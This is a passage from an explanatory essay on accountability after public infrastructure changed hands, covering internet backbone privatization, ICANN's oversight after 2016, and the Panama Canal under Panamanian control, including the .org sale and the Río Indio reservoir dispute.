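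Level 3, the newcomer that could not get agreements, also prospered. The company now called Lumen bought it. Lumen, Hurricane Electric and Cogent are among the carriers with the most connections to other networks, and none of the three was on the list of five in 2000. This suggests that the old group failed to keep newcomers out, although TeleGeography warns that the number of connections does not measure market share.

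It is less clear how much of this was due to privatization. The growth from 217 networks to 50,000 happened while the public backbone was running. The technology also improved rapidly under public funding, with NSFNET's speed rising about 800-fold between 1986 and its last upgrade. And commercial traffic did not strictly require a private backbone, because Congress had loosened the research rule in 1992.

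Keeping NSFNET, though, would have meant using taxpayers' money to subsidize commercial traffic, in competition with companies that already offered to carry it. A single backbone would also have left every network dependent on one operator, and the ANS episode had shown how that operator might behave. The NSF had good reasons to leave the business, but it made a mistake by not first settling the terms on which its successors would connect.

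### The customers who built their own

The carriers that worried Kesan and Shah no longer dominate long-distance capacity, at least between countries. TeleGeography found that backbone carriers still accounted for most demand for international capacity in 2016. By 2024 content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for almost three quarters of it. Their share was at least 80 per cent on routes across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia.

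In 2025 it was 75 per cent worldwide, according to *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026), but that figure also includes AI companies and firms that rent out computing power for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the large cloud companies' networks for global reach, but they are also building private networks between their main data centres.

These figures measure the use of capacity on international routes, so they can't be compared directly with the 80 per cent that five carriers held in 2000. Using a cable is also different from owning it, but the large users increasingly do both. Google invested in its first undersea cable, Unity, which opened in 2010. TeleGeography's list of cables in which content companies have a stake grew from 20 entries in 2017 to more than 60 in August 2026 (Mauldin 2026, *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*). These companies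 are taking part in over two thirds of the cables now planned, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*, though they still need the carriers' land networks to reach many of their users.

Google and Meta have gone beyond what Hirschman called exit, in which a customer leaves for a rival, and become their own suppliers. Obosyan, writing for RIPE Labs, describes connectivity as increasingly part of the largest platforms' own "production stack" rather than just something they buy. Much of their traffic now travels on private networks outside the public internet, where no outside customer has a contract under which to complain about the service. Regulators used merger control to stop WorldCom, but it doesn't apply when a company expands by laying a new cable.

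### Who could leave, and who had been heard

Households gained the most. They had no say over NSFNET and no right to use it for private purposes, so they lost no influence in the handover. They got access to a far larger internet and, at least where several access companies competed, a choice of provider.

American universities had some say in the handover. Merit belonged to universities, the NSF invited their network managers to its workshops, and Congress listened to them. After 1995 their regional networks had to buy the service the NSF had provided. But the fast research network that the NSF had hired MCI to run became the starting point for Internet2, a new university networking effort, which gave researchers an alternative when they needed more than the market offered.

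Small commercial networks fared worst in the transition. Their complaints to Congress had helped make ANS connect with them, but five years later they had no similar way to put pressure on UUNET. They could switch carriers, but a small network typically leased its internet addresses from its carrier and had to renumber its equipment if it left. AOL, by contrast, received a substantial discount from MCI WorldCom because it bought so much. Cheap capacity and new carriers have since given small networks in the big hubs a real choice.

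Buyers elsewhere have worse options. At the end of 2024, a 100-gigabit circuit on the main route between Africa and Europe cost $32,272 a month, 5.9 times the price between London and New York. The internet has no equivalent of INTELSAT's equal-price rule, and no African government had a vote over NSFNET or the carriers that replaced it. But the gap had narrowed from 7.5 times three years earlier, and prices between Johannesburg and London fell by 15 per cent a year after Google's Equiano cable opened.

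## Internet names and addresses after the US government let go

The carriers that replaced NSFNET could build rival backbones, but the internet has only one master list of names. Computers find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. A file called the root sits at the top of the system and lists every ending (.com, .org, .fr) and the servers that hold the names under it. Whoever controls the root decides which endings exist and who runs them. Since 1998 that has largely been the job of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a California non-profit that an international group founded at the US government's request. ICANN also allocates blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries. It worked under contract to the US Commerce Department until 1 October 2016, when the government gave up its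 role and a new body, the Empowered Community, began overseeing ICANN.

ICANN has never had shareholders. It kept the same staff and did the same work after the handover, so the main change was in who could hold it to account.

### What the Commerce Department could do

The department had power over ICANN because it could give the contract to someone else, which no other government could do. Danielle Kehl, then a policy analyst at the Washington think tank New America, told Congress that observers almost unanimously called this an important "backstop" that kept ICANN within its mandate (*Statement of Danielle L. Kehl*, 2015). The department showed that the threat was real in March 2012, when it cancelled the bidding for a new contract because it had received no acceptable proposal, even though ICANN had been doing the work for more than a decade. ICANN tried again and won the contract that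 July.

The legal scholar Michael Froomkin thought the arrangement also helped the US government avoid accountability. An American agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. In 1998 the Commerce Department dropped its plan for such a rule and instead issued a policy statement calling for a private body. ICANN then made everyone who registered a name accept arbitration if a trademark holder complained.

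Froomkin (2000), in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, argued that the department's arrangement with ICANN was illegal however the department described it. If the department was making policy through ICANN, it was violating the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the rules for agencies. If ICANN was independent, the department had unconstitutionally given public power to a private body. Froomkin was a director of a company that arbitrated these disputes, so he was criticizing a rule that brought the company business.

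When the contract ended, his legal argument lost much of its basis, because the department no longer lends ICANN its authority. His underlying concern remains, because people who register names must still follow rules that no legislature passed, and they can no longer ask an American court to hold the department accountable for those rules.

Keeping the contract would have been hard, though. Kehl pointed out that about 1.8 billion people had come online since 2004, most of them outside the United States. After the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for the special American role to end sooner. India had already proposed a UN committee of 50 countries. The United States agreed to leave on condition that no government or intergovernmental organization took its place, which ruled out anything like INTELSAT.

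### The directors whom users elected

For a short time, users elected some of ICANN's directors. In October 2000 about 34,000 people voted online for five of the 19 seats on the board, one for each region of the world. North America elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer and a critic of ICANN. He had to sue ICANN in 2002 to see its records on terms he could accept, and he won.

ICANN abolished the elections that same year. Its president, Stuart Lynn, argued that worldwide online voting was unworkable and that organized groups could capture it. His concern was reasonable, since 34,000 volunteers were a tiny and unrepresentative share of the internet's users. But Auerbach could demand the records because he was a director, and the managers he was questioning could not dismiss him.

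ICANN's board now has sixteen voting directors. According to BTW Media's *sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims*, a Nominating Committee picks eight, constituent groups pick seven, and the president has the last seat. The group that speaks for ordinary users picks one of the seven, and even that director must act in ICANN's interests and does not represent the users.

### Five votes

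The Empowered Community has five members with one vote each:

- the Governmental Advisory Committee, made up of governments;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for users;
- the Address Supporting Organization, made up of the five regional address registries;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the managers of endings such as .fr;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, where companies that sell domain names sit with other businesses, trademark owners and non-commercial groups.

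The Community has no staff or offices, but it can take ICANN to court in California. The thresholds below come from ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023).

| Power | Votes needed | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Approve changes to the fundamental bylaws | 3 for, no more than 1 against | Several times since 2017 |
| Reject changes to the ordinary bylaws | 3 for, no more than 1 against | None; a petition failed in 2026 |
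| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 for, no more than 1 against | None |
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | 3 for, no more than 1 against | None |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Three quarters of that group | None |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 for, no more than 1 against | None |
| Begin an independent review | 3 for, no more than 1 against | None |

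CCWG-Accountability, the working group that designed these powers, wanted to ensure that no group could use a power alone or block the others from using it (*Annex 04*, 2016). The thresholds achieve this, but they also mean that a proposal can fail because groups don't respond. If the governments, the users and the address registries vote to reject a budget and the other two groups never reply, the budget stands, because rejecting it takes four votes. A recall is harder still. The group that proposes it must find two supporters within a week, and the whole procedure can take ten weeks.

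Some of the limits are sensible. If the Community rejects the annual budget, a caretaker budget keeps essential work going so that a dispute over spending doesn't stop the root from working. Governments also lose their vote when the Community challenges a board decision based on their agreed advice. Three votes are then enough for actions that normally require four.

The board cannot change fundamental bylaws without the Community's approval, which sets this power apart from the others. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* describes the power's first use, in 2017, when all five groups approved a new board committee. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) records that they used it again in 2026 for changes to the oversight of ICANN's technical work. Those changes were uncontroversial.

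### The petition that found no second supporter

A more controversial amendment came before the Community at the same time. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability, its security work and its handling of registration data, and by 2026 all three were overdue. In May the board approved this amendment to suspend the reviews while a group drawn from across ICANN worked on a new system. According to the public notice, reproduced in ICANN At-Large's *Standard Bylaws Amendment* (2026), "many voices" in ICANN had asked the board to update its obligations in the meantime.

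The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents users, tried to stop the amendment. Its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) pointed out that the last accountability review had reported in May 2020 and that the next might not report until September 2029. The committee's chair wrote to the other groups asking for their support. The letter, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (2026), said that "remaining in breach" might be better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way.

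The petition needed support from only one other group to move forward. The generic names council called a special Sunday meeting to vote on it, according to the GNSO Council's *Final Proposed Agenda 2026-06-07* (2026). The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) confirmed that the process ended two days later because no other group had supported the petition. The users' committee had also failed in 2025, when it asked the Community to challenge an earlier postponement. It complained that the other groups had dismissed that request without explanation.

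The other groups may simply have agreed with the board. Reviews take a lot of volunteers' time, and the users' committee complained that ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a review that finished in 2018. The replacement may also arrive fairly soon. Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren* reports on a draft, open for comment until 22 December 2026, that would have one review every five years and another every fifteen. Still, the board was able to move deadlines it had already missed, and four of the five groups that oversee it did not think this worth a formal discussion.

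Two days after the petition failed, Avri Doria told an ICANN public forum in Seville that she had been part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Community but was still glad that the mechanisms existed (ICANN, 2026).

### Taking ICANN to independent review

Any person or organization that ICANN has directly harmed can use the Independent Review Process without the Community's support. The claimant and ICANN each choose one panellist, and those two choose a third. The panel decides whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws, and courts can enforce the decision. But the panel cannot overrule a reasonable business judgement by the board. The process also excludes disputes over internet addresses and over who runs a country-code domain.

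The dispute over .web was a hard test of this process. In July 2016 a small company called Nu Dotco won the right to run .web at auction for $135 million. Verisign, which already ran .com, had secretly supplied the money in return for Nu Dotco's promise to transfer the contract to it. The runner-up, Afilias, argued that this broke the auction rules and began a review in 2018. In 2021 the panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by moving towards a contract with Nu Dotco without deciding whether Afilias was right.

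Afilias had won the first review, but it did not get .web. The panel sent the question back to the board, which decided in 2023 that Nu Dotco had not broken the rules. Afilias's successor then began a second review. By then, seven years had passed since the auction, and nobody could register a .web name.

Something similar had happened with .africa under the rules in force before 2016. DotConnectAfrica won its review in 2015, but ICANN later gave .africa to a South African rival. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost. It had earlier persuaded the review panel that applicants had signed away their right to sue, and the courts held it to that position. Independent review is almost the only forum open to applicants like this one.

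CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, an opinion article, argues from such cases that a ruling is worth little if the winner cannot get the name. That seems too harsh. Courts that find fault with a government agency often tell it to decide again instead of making the decision themselves. A ruling can also help others. CircleID's *Whose Precedent Gets Remembered?* credits DotConnectAfrica with establishing a principle that Amazon later used in its dispute. But a second decision by the same board is a weak remedy for a company that has already paid lawyers for years, and small applicants may never bring a challenge.

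### The attempt to sell .org

Many charities and campaign groups use .org. Public Interest Registry, which runs it, belongs to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet standards and access. In June 2019 ICANN removed the 10 per cent annual limit on .org price rises, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments it had received opposed the change. That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

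The Internet Society had a reasonable case for selling. It depended on a single business for most of its income, and the sale would have given it a large endowment. Ethos also offered to keep price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year for a limited period and to let a council veto changes to policies on free expression. But a price that rises 10 per cent a year more than doubles in eight years, and the registry would have taken on about $360 million of debt.

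The Empowered Community could do little about the sale. Its powers cover ICANN's bylaws, budgets and directors, but it has no vote on who runs a domain ending. On 31 December 2019 the address registries became the first group to use their right to inspect ICANN's records, asking how ICANN would judge the sale. Domain Incite reports that ICANN's general counsel refused because the right covered only accounts and board minutes. In some ways the inspection right was weaker than ICANN's disclosure policy for the general public.

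California's attorney general had much more power, because he supervises non-profits incorporated in the state, including ICANN. In January 2020 the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded documents about the sale. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject it, citing the debt and the secrecy around Ethos's investors, and warned that his office would take "whatever action necessary". On 30 April ICANN's board used its contractual right to refuse a change of control.

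ICANN might have refused anyway, since thousands of organizations were protesting and the board gave substantial reasons of its own. ICANN's contract let it block a new owner, and a public official could investigate ICANN while it decided. Intelsat's former members had neither protection when investment funds bought that company. Becerra was in effect ICANN's remaining supervisor, a role the designers of the 2016 handover had not created. He answered to California's voters, so a charity in Kenya with a .org address was lucky that his view of the public interest matched its own.

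### The price of a .com name

The US government kept some control over .com after the 2016 handover. Verisign runs .com under a contract with ICANN, but a separate agreement with the Commerce Department still limits the wholesale price. The department froze the price at $7.85 a year in 2012. In 2018 it agreed to allow rises of up to 7 per cent in four of every six years. ICANN added the new terms to its own contract with Verisign in 2020, and Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for work on the security of the domain name system.

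Verisign then raised the price four times, each time by the maximum allowed, to $10.26 in September 2024. With about 150 million .com names, the extra $2.41 brings in roughly $360 million a year. The agreement allows further rises from late October 2026. ICANN's contract gives Verisign a strong right to renewal, so no rival gets a regular chance to offer a lower price.

Verisign replies that .com has an excellent record of staying online, that registrars add their own mark-up, and that customers can choose from more than a thousand other endings. The last point is a good one for a new business, but an established business that leaves .com has to change its e-mail addresses and risks losing customers who can't find it. Ten dollars a year is not much to pay to avoid that, so Verisign could raise the price without losing many established businesses. By contrast, the price of carrying data on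 the backbone fell enormously once new carriers could enter.

ICANN maintains that it is not a price regulator and leaves .com prices to the US government. The Empowered Community cannot reject a registry's contract, and a review panel cannot set a price. A .com owner who objects to the price would do better to write to their member of Congress, but most owners outside the United States don't have one.

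### Koppell's diagnosis

Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, thought that ICANN's critics were asking for incompatible things. In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) he separated five meanings of the word:

1. Transparency: did the organization reveal the facts of its performance?
2. Liability: did it face consequences?
3. Controllability: did it do what its principal wanted?
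4. Responsibility: did it follow the rules?
5. Responsiveness: did it meet the needs of the people it serves?

An organization that tries to satisfy all five at once may fail at each of them, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". ICANN was his main example. The Commerce Department expected it to carry out American policy, while users and companies around the world expected it to respond to them. ICANN tried to be responsive by holding elections in 2000, but dropped them when they interfered with running a stable organization.

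Koppell's diagnosis still helps to explain the .org affair. In 2019 ICANN justified lifting the price limit partly on grounds of consistency, since it wanted to treat .org like other endings. Ten months later it blocked the sale on public-interest grounds. Each decision was defensible by its own standard, but charities could hardly have predicted the second from the first. The 2016 reforms probably made this problem worse by ending the Commerce Department's contract and adding five overseers with different interests. Koppell's argument has a limit, though, because the disorder would be cured by a single overseer with clear wishes, and the most likely candidate for ICANN was the US government.

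### Who could capture the system

The best argument for the present arrangement is that no government or company can take control of the root by itself. Governments share one vote in five. In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions. Other countries found this reassuring, because if ICANN could remove Russia's endings on request, it could remove theirs too.

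Governments could have demanded a different approach in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of its agreements on the information society. They kept the existing one, in which companies, technical experts and civil groups take part alongside states. They also made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting, permanent. Participants can question ICANN in public there, but the Forum cannot order ICANN to do anything. CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026* lists multilingual access and Africa's technical community among ICANN's subjects for the 2026 meeting in Nairobi.

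Critics worry less about a seizure than about the steady influence of registries, which run domain endings, and registrars, which sell domain names. These companies supply nearly all of ICANN's income. They also form one of the two houses of the generic names council. Most council decisions, including the vote on the 2026 petition, need a majority in both houses, so the companies can block them. They can't control the other four groups in the Empowered Community. Froomkin complained in 2000 that ICANN's structure gave "overwhelming weight to corporate voices".

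The users' committee made a similar charge in its petition, accusing ICANN of neglecting the reviews in favour of the 2026 round of new domain endings, which brings in a lot of money. CircleID's *The 2026 New gTLD Round* questions whether the round will give users cheaper, safer or more accessible names. New endings give buyers alternatives to .com, so the companies' interests and the users' sometimes coincide. But the companies can pay people to attend ICANN's meetings all year, while most users don't know the meetings exist.

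The most serious breakdown involved internet addresses and happened outside ICANN itself. AFRINIC, the regional registry for Africa, tried to take back millions of addresses from a company called Cloud Innovation, which went to court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based. In 2021 a court temporarily froze the registry's bank accounts. AFRINIC later lost a working board and went into receivership. The receiver annulled an election in June 2025, and another vote in September produced new directors. CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* discusses a constitution proposed in 2026 to prevent a repeat. Cloud Innovation's lawsuits helped to paralyse AFRINIC for years, although the company never controlled it. African networks that needed addresses could not take the matter to ICANN's Independent Review Process, which excludes such claims, or get the same service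 from another region's registry.

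## The Panama Canal under a national public authority

The United States opened the Panama Canal in 1914 and handed it to Panama on 31 December 1999, under a treaty the two countries had signed in 1977. More than two thirds of Panama's voters approved the treaty, and the US Senate passed it 68 to 32, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Greatest Maritime Infrastructure Project Ever Still Benefits US*. The canal passed from one state to another without being sold, and no investor received a share in it. But Panama decided to run it for profit, which the United States had not done.

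### Two boards

From 1979 a US agency, the Panama Canal Commission, ran the canal. According to GAO's *Panama Canal Commission* (1993), the commission's board had five Americans and four Panamanians. The US President appointed all nine and could dismiss them without giving a reason, although Panama proposed the four Panamanians and could have them removed.

The Panamanians could never win a vote that split along national lines. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* required the American members to vote as the Defense Department's member directed. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that studied the commission for the US government, could not find another federal body with such a rule. In 1993, the firm, the board and GAO recommended abolishing the rule, but Congress kept it.

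Panama wrote the commission's successor, the Panama Canal Authority, into its constitution. *Title XIV of the Political Constitution* makes the canal an "inalienable patrimony" of the nation, so a government would have to change the constitution before selling it. The authority has its own property and a budget separate from the government's. *Law No. 19* (1997) adds detailed rules, including a requirement that every director be a Panamanian citizen.

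| | Commission, 1979–1999 | Authority, since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Five Americans and four Panamanians | Eleven Panamanians |
| Who chooses them | The US President, with the Senate's consent for the Americans | Panama's President chooses the chair, and nine others with the approval of the cabinet and legislature; the legislature chooses one |
| Who can dismiss them | The US President, at any time | The legislature can dismiss its own director freely; the nine can lose their seats only for an offence or proven incompetence |
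| Who approves tolls | The US President, after public hearings | Panama's cabinet |
| Outside auditor | GAO, every year | Panama's Comptroller General, but only after the authority has spent the money |

These rules partly protect the board from a president who wants quick results. Panama's presidents serve five-year terms, while the nine directors serve nine-year terms. Three of the nine leave every three years, so each president replaces either three or six. A president who replaces six and also names the chair will have chosen seven of the eleven directors by the end of the term. The legislature has to ratify the six, though, and they would be hard to remove if they later disagreed with the president.

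The authority's inspector general is probably weaker than the commission's, who reported to Congress as well as to the board. Arthur Andersen proposed that the office answer only to the board and management, and GAO objected that Congress should keep receiving its reports. Panama's law is closer to that proposal, since the board appoints and removes the inspector general. Still, the chair must report every year to the President, the legislature and the Comptroller General, and the legislature can reject the authority's budget.

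The handover made the canal much more accountable to Panamanians. Previously they had only four directors, who could always be outvoted, but now they elect the politicians who choose the whole board. American voters lost that same power, and voters in other countries never had it.

### Who pays for the profit

The commission set tolls to cover its costs. It lost $3.6 million in fiscal year 1992 and made $3.0 million in 1993, on revenue of $527 million. GAO noted that it still had to recover the remaining $0.6 million. In October 1999 the canal's administrator, Alberto Alemán Zubieta, told American business people that instead of only covering its costs, the canal would now earn a profit for the "2.7 million Panamanians who will be its owners" (MarineLink, *Panama Canal To Be Run As Business After Handover*, 1999).

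Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that it costs the canal $150,000 to take a ship through, and that a longer route would cost the shipowner $400,000. A canal run to break even charges $150,000, saving the owner $250,000. A canal run for profit can charge $350,000. The owner still uses the canal because it saves $50,000, but the other $200,000 now goes to Panama.

Shipowners pay the tolls first, then try to pass them on to the cargo's owners and their customers, many of whom are American. Almost 75 per cent of the canal's cargo travels to or from the United States, according to Cronkite News (2025), which also quotes President Trump's complaint that Panama severely overcharges American ships. Tolls that are high for everyone are not necessarily unfair to Americans, though, and the old tolls had mostly benefited American trade.

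The economic historians Noel Maurer and Carlos Yu tried to measure that benefit in *The Big Ditch* (2011). They found that in its early years the canal mainly lowered transport costs, and that the United States captured most of the savings, largely through shipping between its own coasts. They also estimated that American coercion in the original treaty negotiations had cost Panama as much as 1.6 times its annual national income. Panama's profit can therefore be seen as late compensation. But the people who now pay for it aren't the ones who gained in the 1920s, and some of them live in countries poorer than Panama. Title XIV has no counterpart to INTELSAT's equal-price rule, which spared poor countries the full cost of their little-used routes.

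### Whether Panama ran it better

The Panama Canal Authority's *The Panama Canal Commemorates 26 Years Under Panamanian Administration* (2025) reports that the authority has paid the Panamanian treasury 31.231 billion balboas (US$31.231 billion) over 26 years, an average of $1.2 billion a year. In fiscal year 1999, the last full one under the United States, the canal collected only $568.9 million in tolls and made a profit of $29.4 million, according to FreightWaves' *Panama Canal Posts Profit; Smooth Transition Set*.

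The comparison somewhat overstates the authority's performance because it ignores inflation and includes later income from larger locks that opened in 2016. Panama had also received a payment for each ton of shipping before the handover, and the constitution required only that the authority pay at least the same rate. Even so, these factors seem unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

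The time ships spent in canal waters also fell, from 33 hours to 23 in less than ten years, according to an anniversary article in AJOT, a shipping trade publication. The article reads like the authority's own account, so the figure probably comes from the authority. But the improvement predates the new locks, so it came from running the old canal better.

The evidence on accidents is poor. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute, writes that accident rates have dropped under Panamanian management but gives no numbers. Prospect's *After the Suez blockage, is there danger on the Panama Canal?* (2021) reports that attempts to widen the canal increased accidents. Both could be true if accidents fell at first and rose again once larger ships arrived.

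In *The Big Ditch*, Maurer and Yu concluded that Panama ran the canal better than the United States had. Princeton University Press's summary of the book says sceptics had thought this impossible for a young country plagued by corruption. Maurer and Yu's conclusion is more independent than the authority's figures, but it does not show that the change of owner caused the improvement. By their account, Panamanians had begun to transform the canal's management and make it profitable after 1990, while the Americans still had a majority on the board.

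Much also stayed the same. Alemán ran the canal before and after the handover, and the constitution required the new authority to keep the commission's departments, policies and labour agreements until it changed them by law. The United States might have made similar gains by letting the same managers charge more. It had little reason to, since the money would have come mainly from American trade.

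The canal did better once its managers had to make a profit, which gives some support to defenders of private ownership. But the canal had no private shareholders. The closest thing to an owner was the Panamanian treasury, and citizens could vote against the politicians who spent the money it received.

### The vote on the new locks

By the early 2000s many newer ships were too large for the canal. The authority spent five years on a plan for larger locks, commissioning more than a hundred studies, and Panama held a referendum on the plan in October 2006. More than three quarters of those who voted approved it, but only about 43 per cent of registered voters took part, so the yes votes came from roughly a third of the electorate.

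Low turnout does not make the result invalid, and people who stayed at home may have expected the plan to pass. The referendum still allowed much broader participation than INTELSAT's members or NSFNET's users ever had. Every adult citizen could vote on whether to build one of the most expensive projects in the country's history, whereas ICANN's online voters had only chosen directors.

The referendum gave voters no say in who would build the locks. Three consortiums submitted sealed bids in March 2009, after 15 months of contentious negotiations. The winner was led by the Spanish company Sacyr, which American officials had described in a diplomatic cable as "nearly bankrupt". The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the consortium also included a Panamanian construction company that belonged to Alemán's family and in which he had once owned stock. An administrator whose relatives are bidding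 needs strong outside scrutiny, even though sealed bids make favouritism harder and a family connection doesn't prove it. Panama's Comptroller General could examine the spending only after the money was spent.

National pride made scrutiny harder still. In 2016 the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that even residents who criticized the canal's management in private were reluctant to speak up, for fear of seeming unpatriotic. Eldon Gath, an American geologist who had written a report for the authority on the earthquake risk from faults under the canal, recalled that Ricardo Martinelli, then Panama's president, went on the attack afterward. Panamanian citizens have more formal power over the canal than any American voter had, but that power is less useful if questioning the canal's management looks disloyal.

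### The families on the Indio river

Every ship that passes through the locks uses fresh water from Gatún Lake, which depends on rain and also supplies drinking water. During the drought of 2022 to 2024, traffic slowed, fees rose sharply and many shipping companies looked for other routes, according to Americas Quarterly's *Q&A* with the canal's administrator.

The authority plans to build a reservoir on the Indio river, west of the canal. An 8.7-kilometre tunnel would carry enough water to Gatún Lake for 10 to 15 transits a day. La Prensa's *Canal inicia negociación individual con familias de río Indio* (2026) puts the cost at about $1.5 billion and the flooded area at 4,600 hectares. About 550 families in 38 communities would have to move.

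The authority did hold more than 200 meetings with these families between May 2025 and February 2026, and it produced a compensation plan that follows the resettlement standard of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies. Under the plan, the authority promises to pay for new houses, replace crops and livestock, and make up for lost earnings. In September 2026 it also set up a committee with other state bodies to see that these promises are kept, according to Panamá América's *Río Indio* (2026).

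Many of the families don't want to move. That same month, La Estrella de Panamá's *Cambio de mando en el Canal de Panamá reaviva el conflicto* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of the farming communities along the middle of the river rejected any relocation. In November, 20 community representatives took their worries to the country's Catholic bishops (La Estrella de Panamá, *Campesinos de Río Indio expresan a obispos católicos su preocupación*, 2026), and Prensa Latina's *Farmers reject new artificial reservoir for Panama Canal* (2026) reported that farmers were still opposed. The Church, which had been trying to mediate since at least July, can embarrass the authority but has no power to stop the project.

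Even the number of families is uncertain. Newsroom Panama's *The ACP and the Communities of Río Indio* (2026) reported that in July the authority cited 423 families inside the future reservoir area. The later figure of 550 may include families just outside it.

The meetings settled general rules for compensation, and the authority has now begun to negotiate with each family separately. Separate talks are reasonable because one household may lose a house and another a field of crops, but they also make it harder for the families to bargain together. Each family has to decide whether to hold out while its neighbours sign. The authority hopes to invite bids for the final design and construction in 2027.

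More democracy at the national level would not necessarily help the 550 families. If each family has four adults, together they would have 2,200 votes in a country of more than four million people, most of whom would benefit from the canal's income and many of whom would drink the water. A national referendum would probably go against the families, even if the whole valley voted no. Grant and Keohane's participation model gives them a stronger claim than their numbers do, because their homes would be flooded. In practice, the authority has given them a say in the terms of their removal but much less say in whether they are removed.

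### Customers without a vote

American law once reserved places on the canal's board for people with experience of an American shipping line, of ports or the export trade, and of labour matters. In 1996 Congress abolished those places and asked instead for directors with an "independent perspective". American shippers therefore lost their indirect representation nearly four years before Panama took over. Foreign shippers had never had any. The authority can now appoint foreigners to an advisory board, but its own directors choose them.

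Louis Sola, a US shipping regulator and an important critic of the authority, still thinks well of it. In 2024 the drought forced the authority to cut transits, turn away some kinds of ship and auction some places, and Sola went to Panama to find out how it was coping. In *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola to the Senate Committee on Commerce*, he said that the authority's managers had seemed fully open with him and that it had run the canal "very ably". He was speaking for himself and not for his agency, the Federal Maritime Commission. He wanted Congress to protect the authority's independence, and he asked for closer and more frequent consultation with the canal's users.

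Auctioning transit slots during a drought gives them to the ships that would lose most by waiting, and the money goes to the Panamanian public. But it also lets a company with a valuable cargo go ahead of one carrying something cheap that people may need just as much.

Users can put pressure on the authority by leaving, as many did during the drought, but this works best for ships with another reasonable route. The US government can also threaten penalties. Sola said that if his commission found Panama's practices harmful to American shipping, it could impose large daily fines or bar Panamanian-registered ships from American ports. A small country that depends on the canal has neither form of leverage. The handover ended the US government's formal control, but Panama still has to listen to it because the American market is so large.

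### The ports at either end

The canal authority decides which ships pass through the canal and what they pay. For almost three decades, Panama Ports Company, a private company owned by the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, ran the container ports of Balboa, on the Pacific side, and Cristóbal, on the Atlantic side. Ships can pass through the canal without stopping at either port. People who say that a Hong Kong company controlled the canal are confusing it with the ports. The canal and the ports are not entirely separate, however, because the authority must approve any construction along the canal's banks.

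*The role of Panama Canal in global shipping* describes how Panama put the ports out to international bidding before the canal handover. The government awarded the Hutchison company a 25-year contract in 1997 and extended it for another 25 years in 2021. The contract was a concession, a right to operate the ports for a limited time, so the state never gave them up permanently.

Early in 2026 Panama's Supreme Court annulled the contract. In February President José Raúl Mulino ordered the state to occupy the terminals temporarily. gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that the annulment followed pressure from President Trump, and that China had warned Panama of a "heavy price". A national court can check a private operator, as this one did and INTELSAT's former members never could. But with two great powers pressing Panama from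 opposite sides, outsiders can't easily tell how much the outcome depended on pressure and how much on law.

Recovering the ports may be expensive. Panama Ports Company is claiming at least $2 billion in international arbitration, in which private judges decide a dispute instead of a national court. In August its parent company began a separate case under an investment treaty, seeking more than $1.5 billion. Together the claims equal almost three years of the canal's average payments to the treasury. Panama Ports Company has also started arbitration in London against the Danish shipping group Maersk over the same terminals.

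Those sums look high next to the terminals' sale value. CK Hutchison had agreed in 2025 to sell 43 ports for more than $19 billion, and the two in Panama made up about 4 per cent of the deal's value, or roughly $800 million. Claims for damages can include future profits, and the two cases may overlap. Denise Wong, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects the cases to take years and says such claims often shrink a great deal. Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, thinks a financial settlement is most likely.

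The wider sale had still not gone through by August. China objected to the role of BlackRock, an American investment firm, so CK Hutchison invited Chinese state-owned companies to join the buyers. In November, Panama's finance ministry said it would pay an international law firm $3.8 million to defend the country in the treaty case, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

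## Civilian nuclear power after the US government monopoly

Private companies own most of the nuclear power plants in the United States, but the government developed the technology for weapons during the Second World War. For the next nine years, it let nobody else use the technology commercially. In 1954 it gave up the monopoly without selling any plants. Companies could now build their own reactors if they obtained a licence, and anyone whom a reactor might harm could demand a hearing. This right resembles ICANN's Independent Review Process, except that a party who loses a nuclear hearing can then go to an ordinary court.

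### From monopoly to licence

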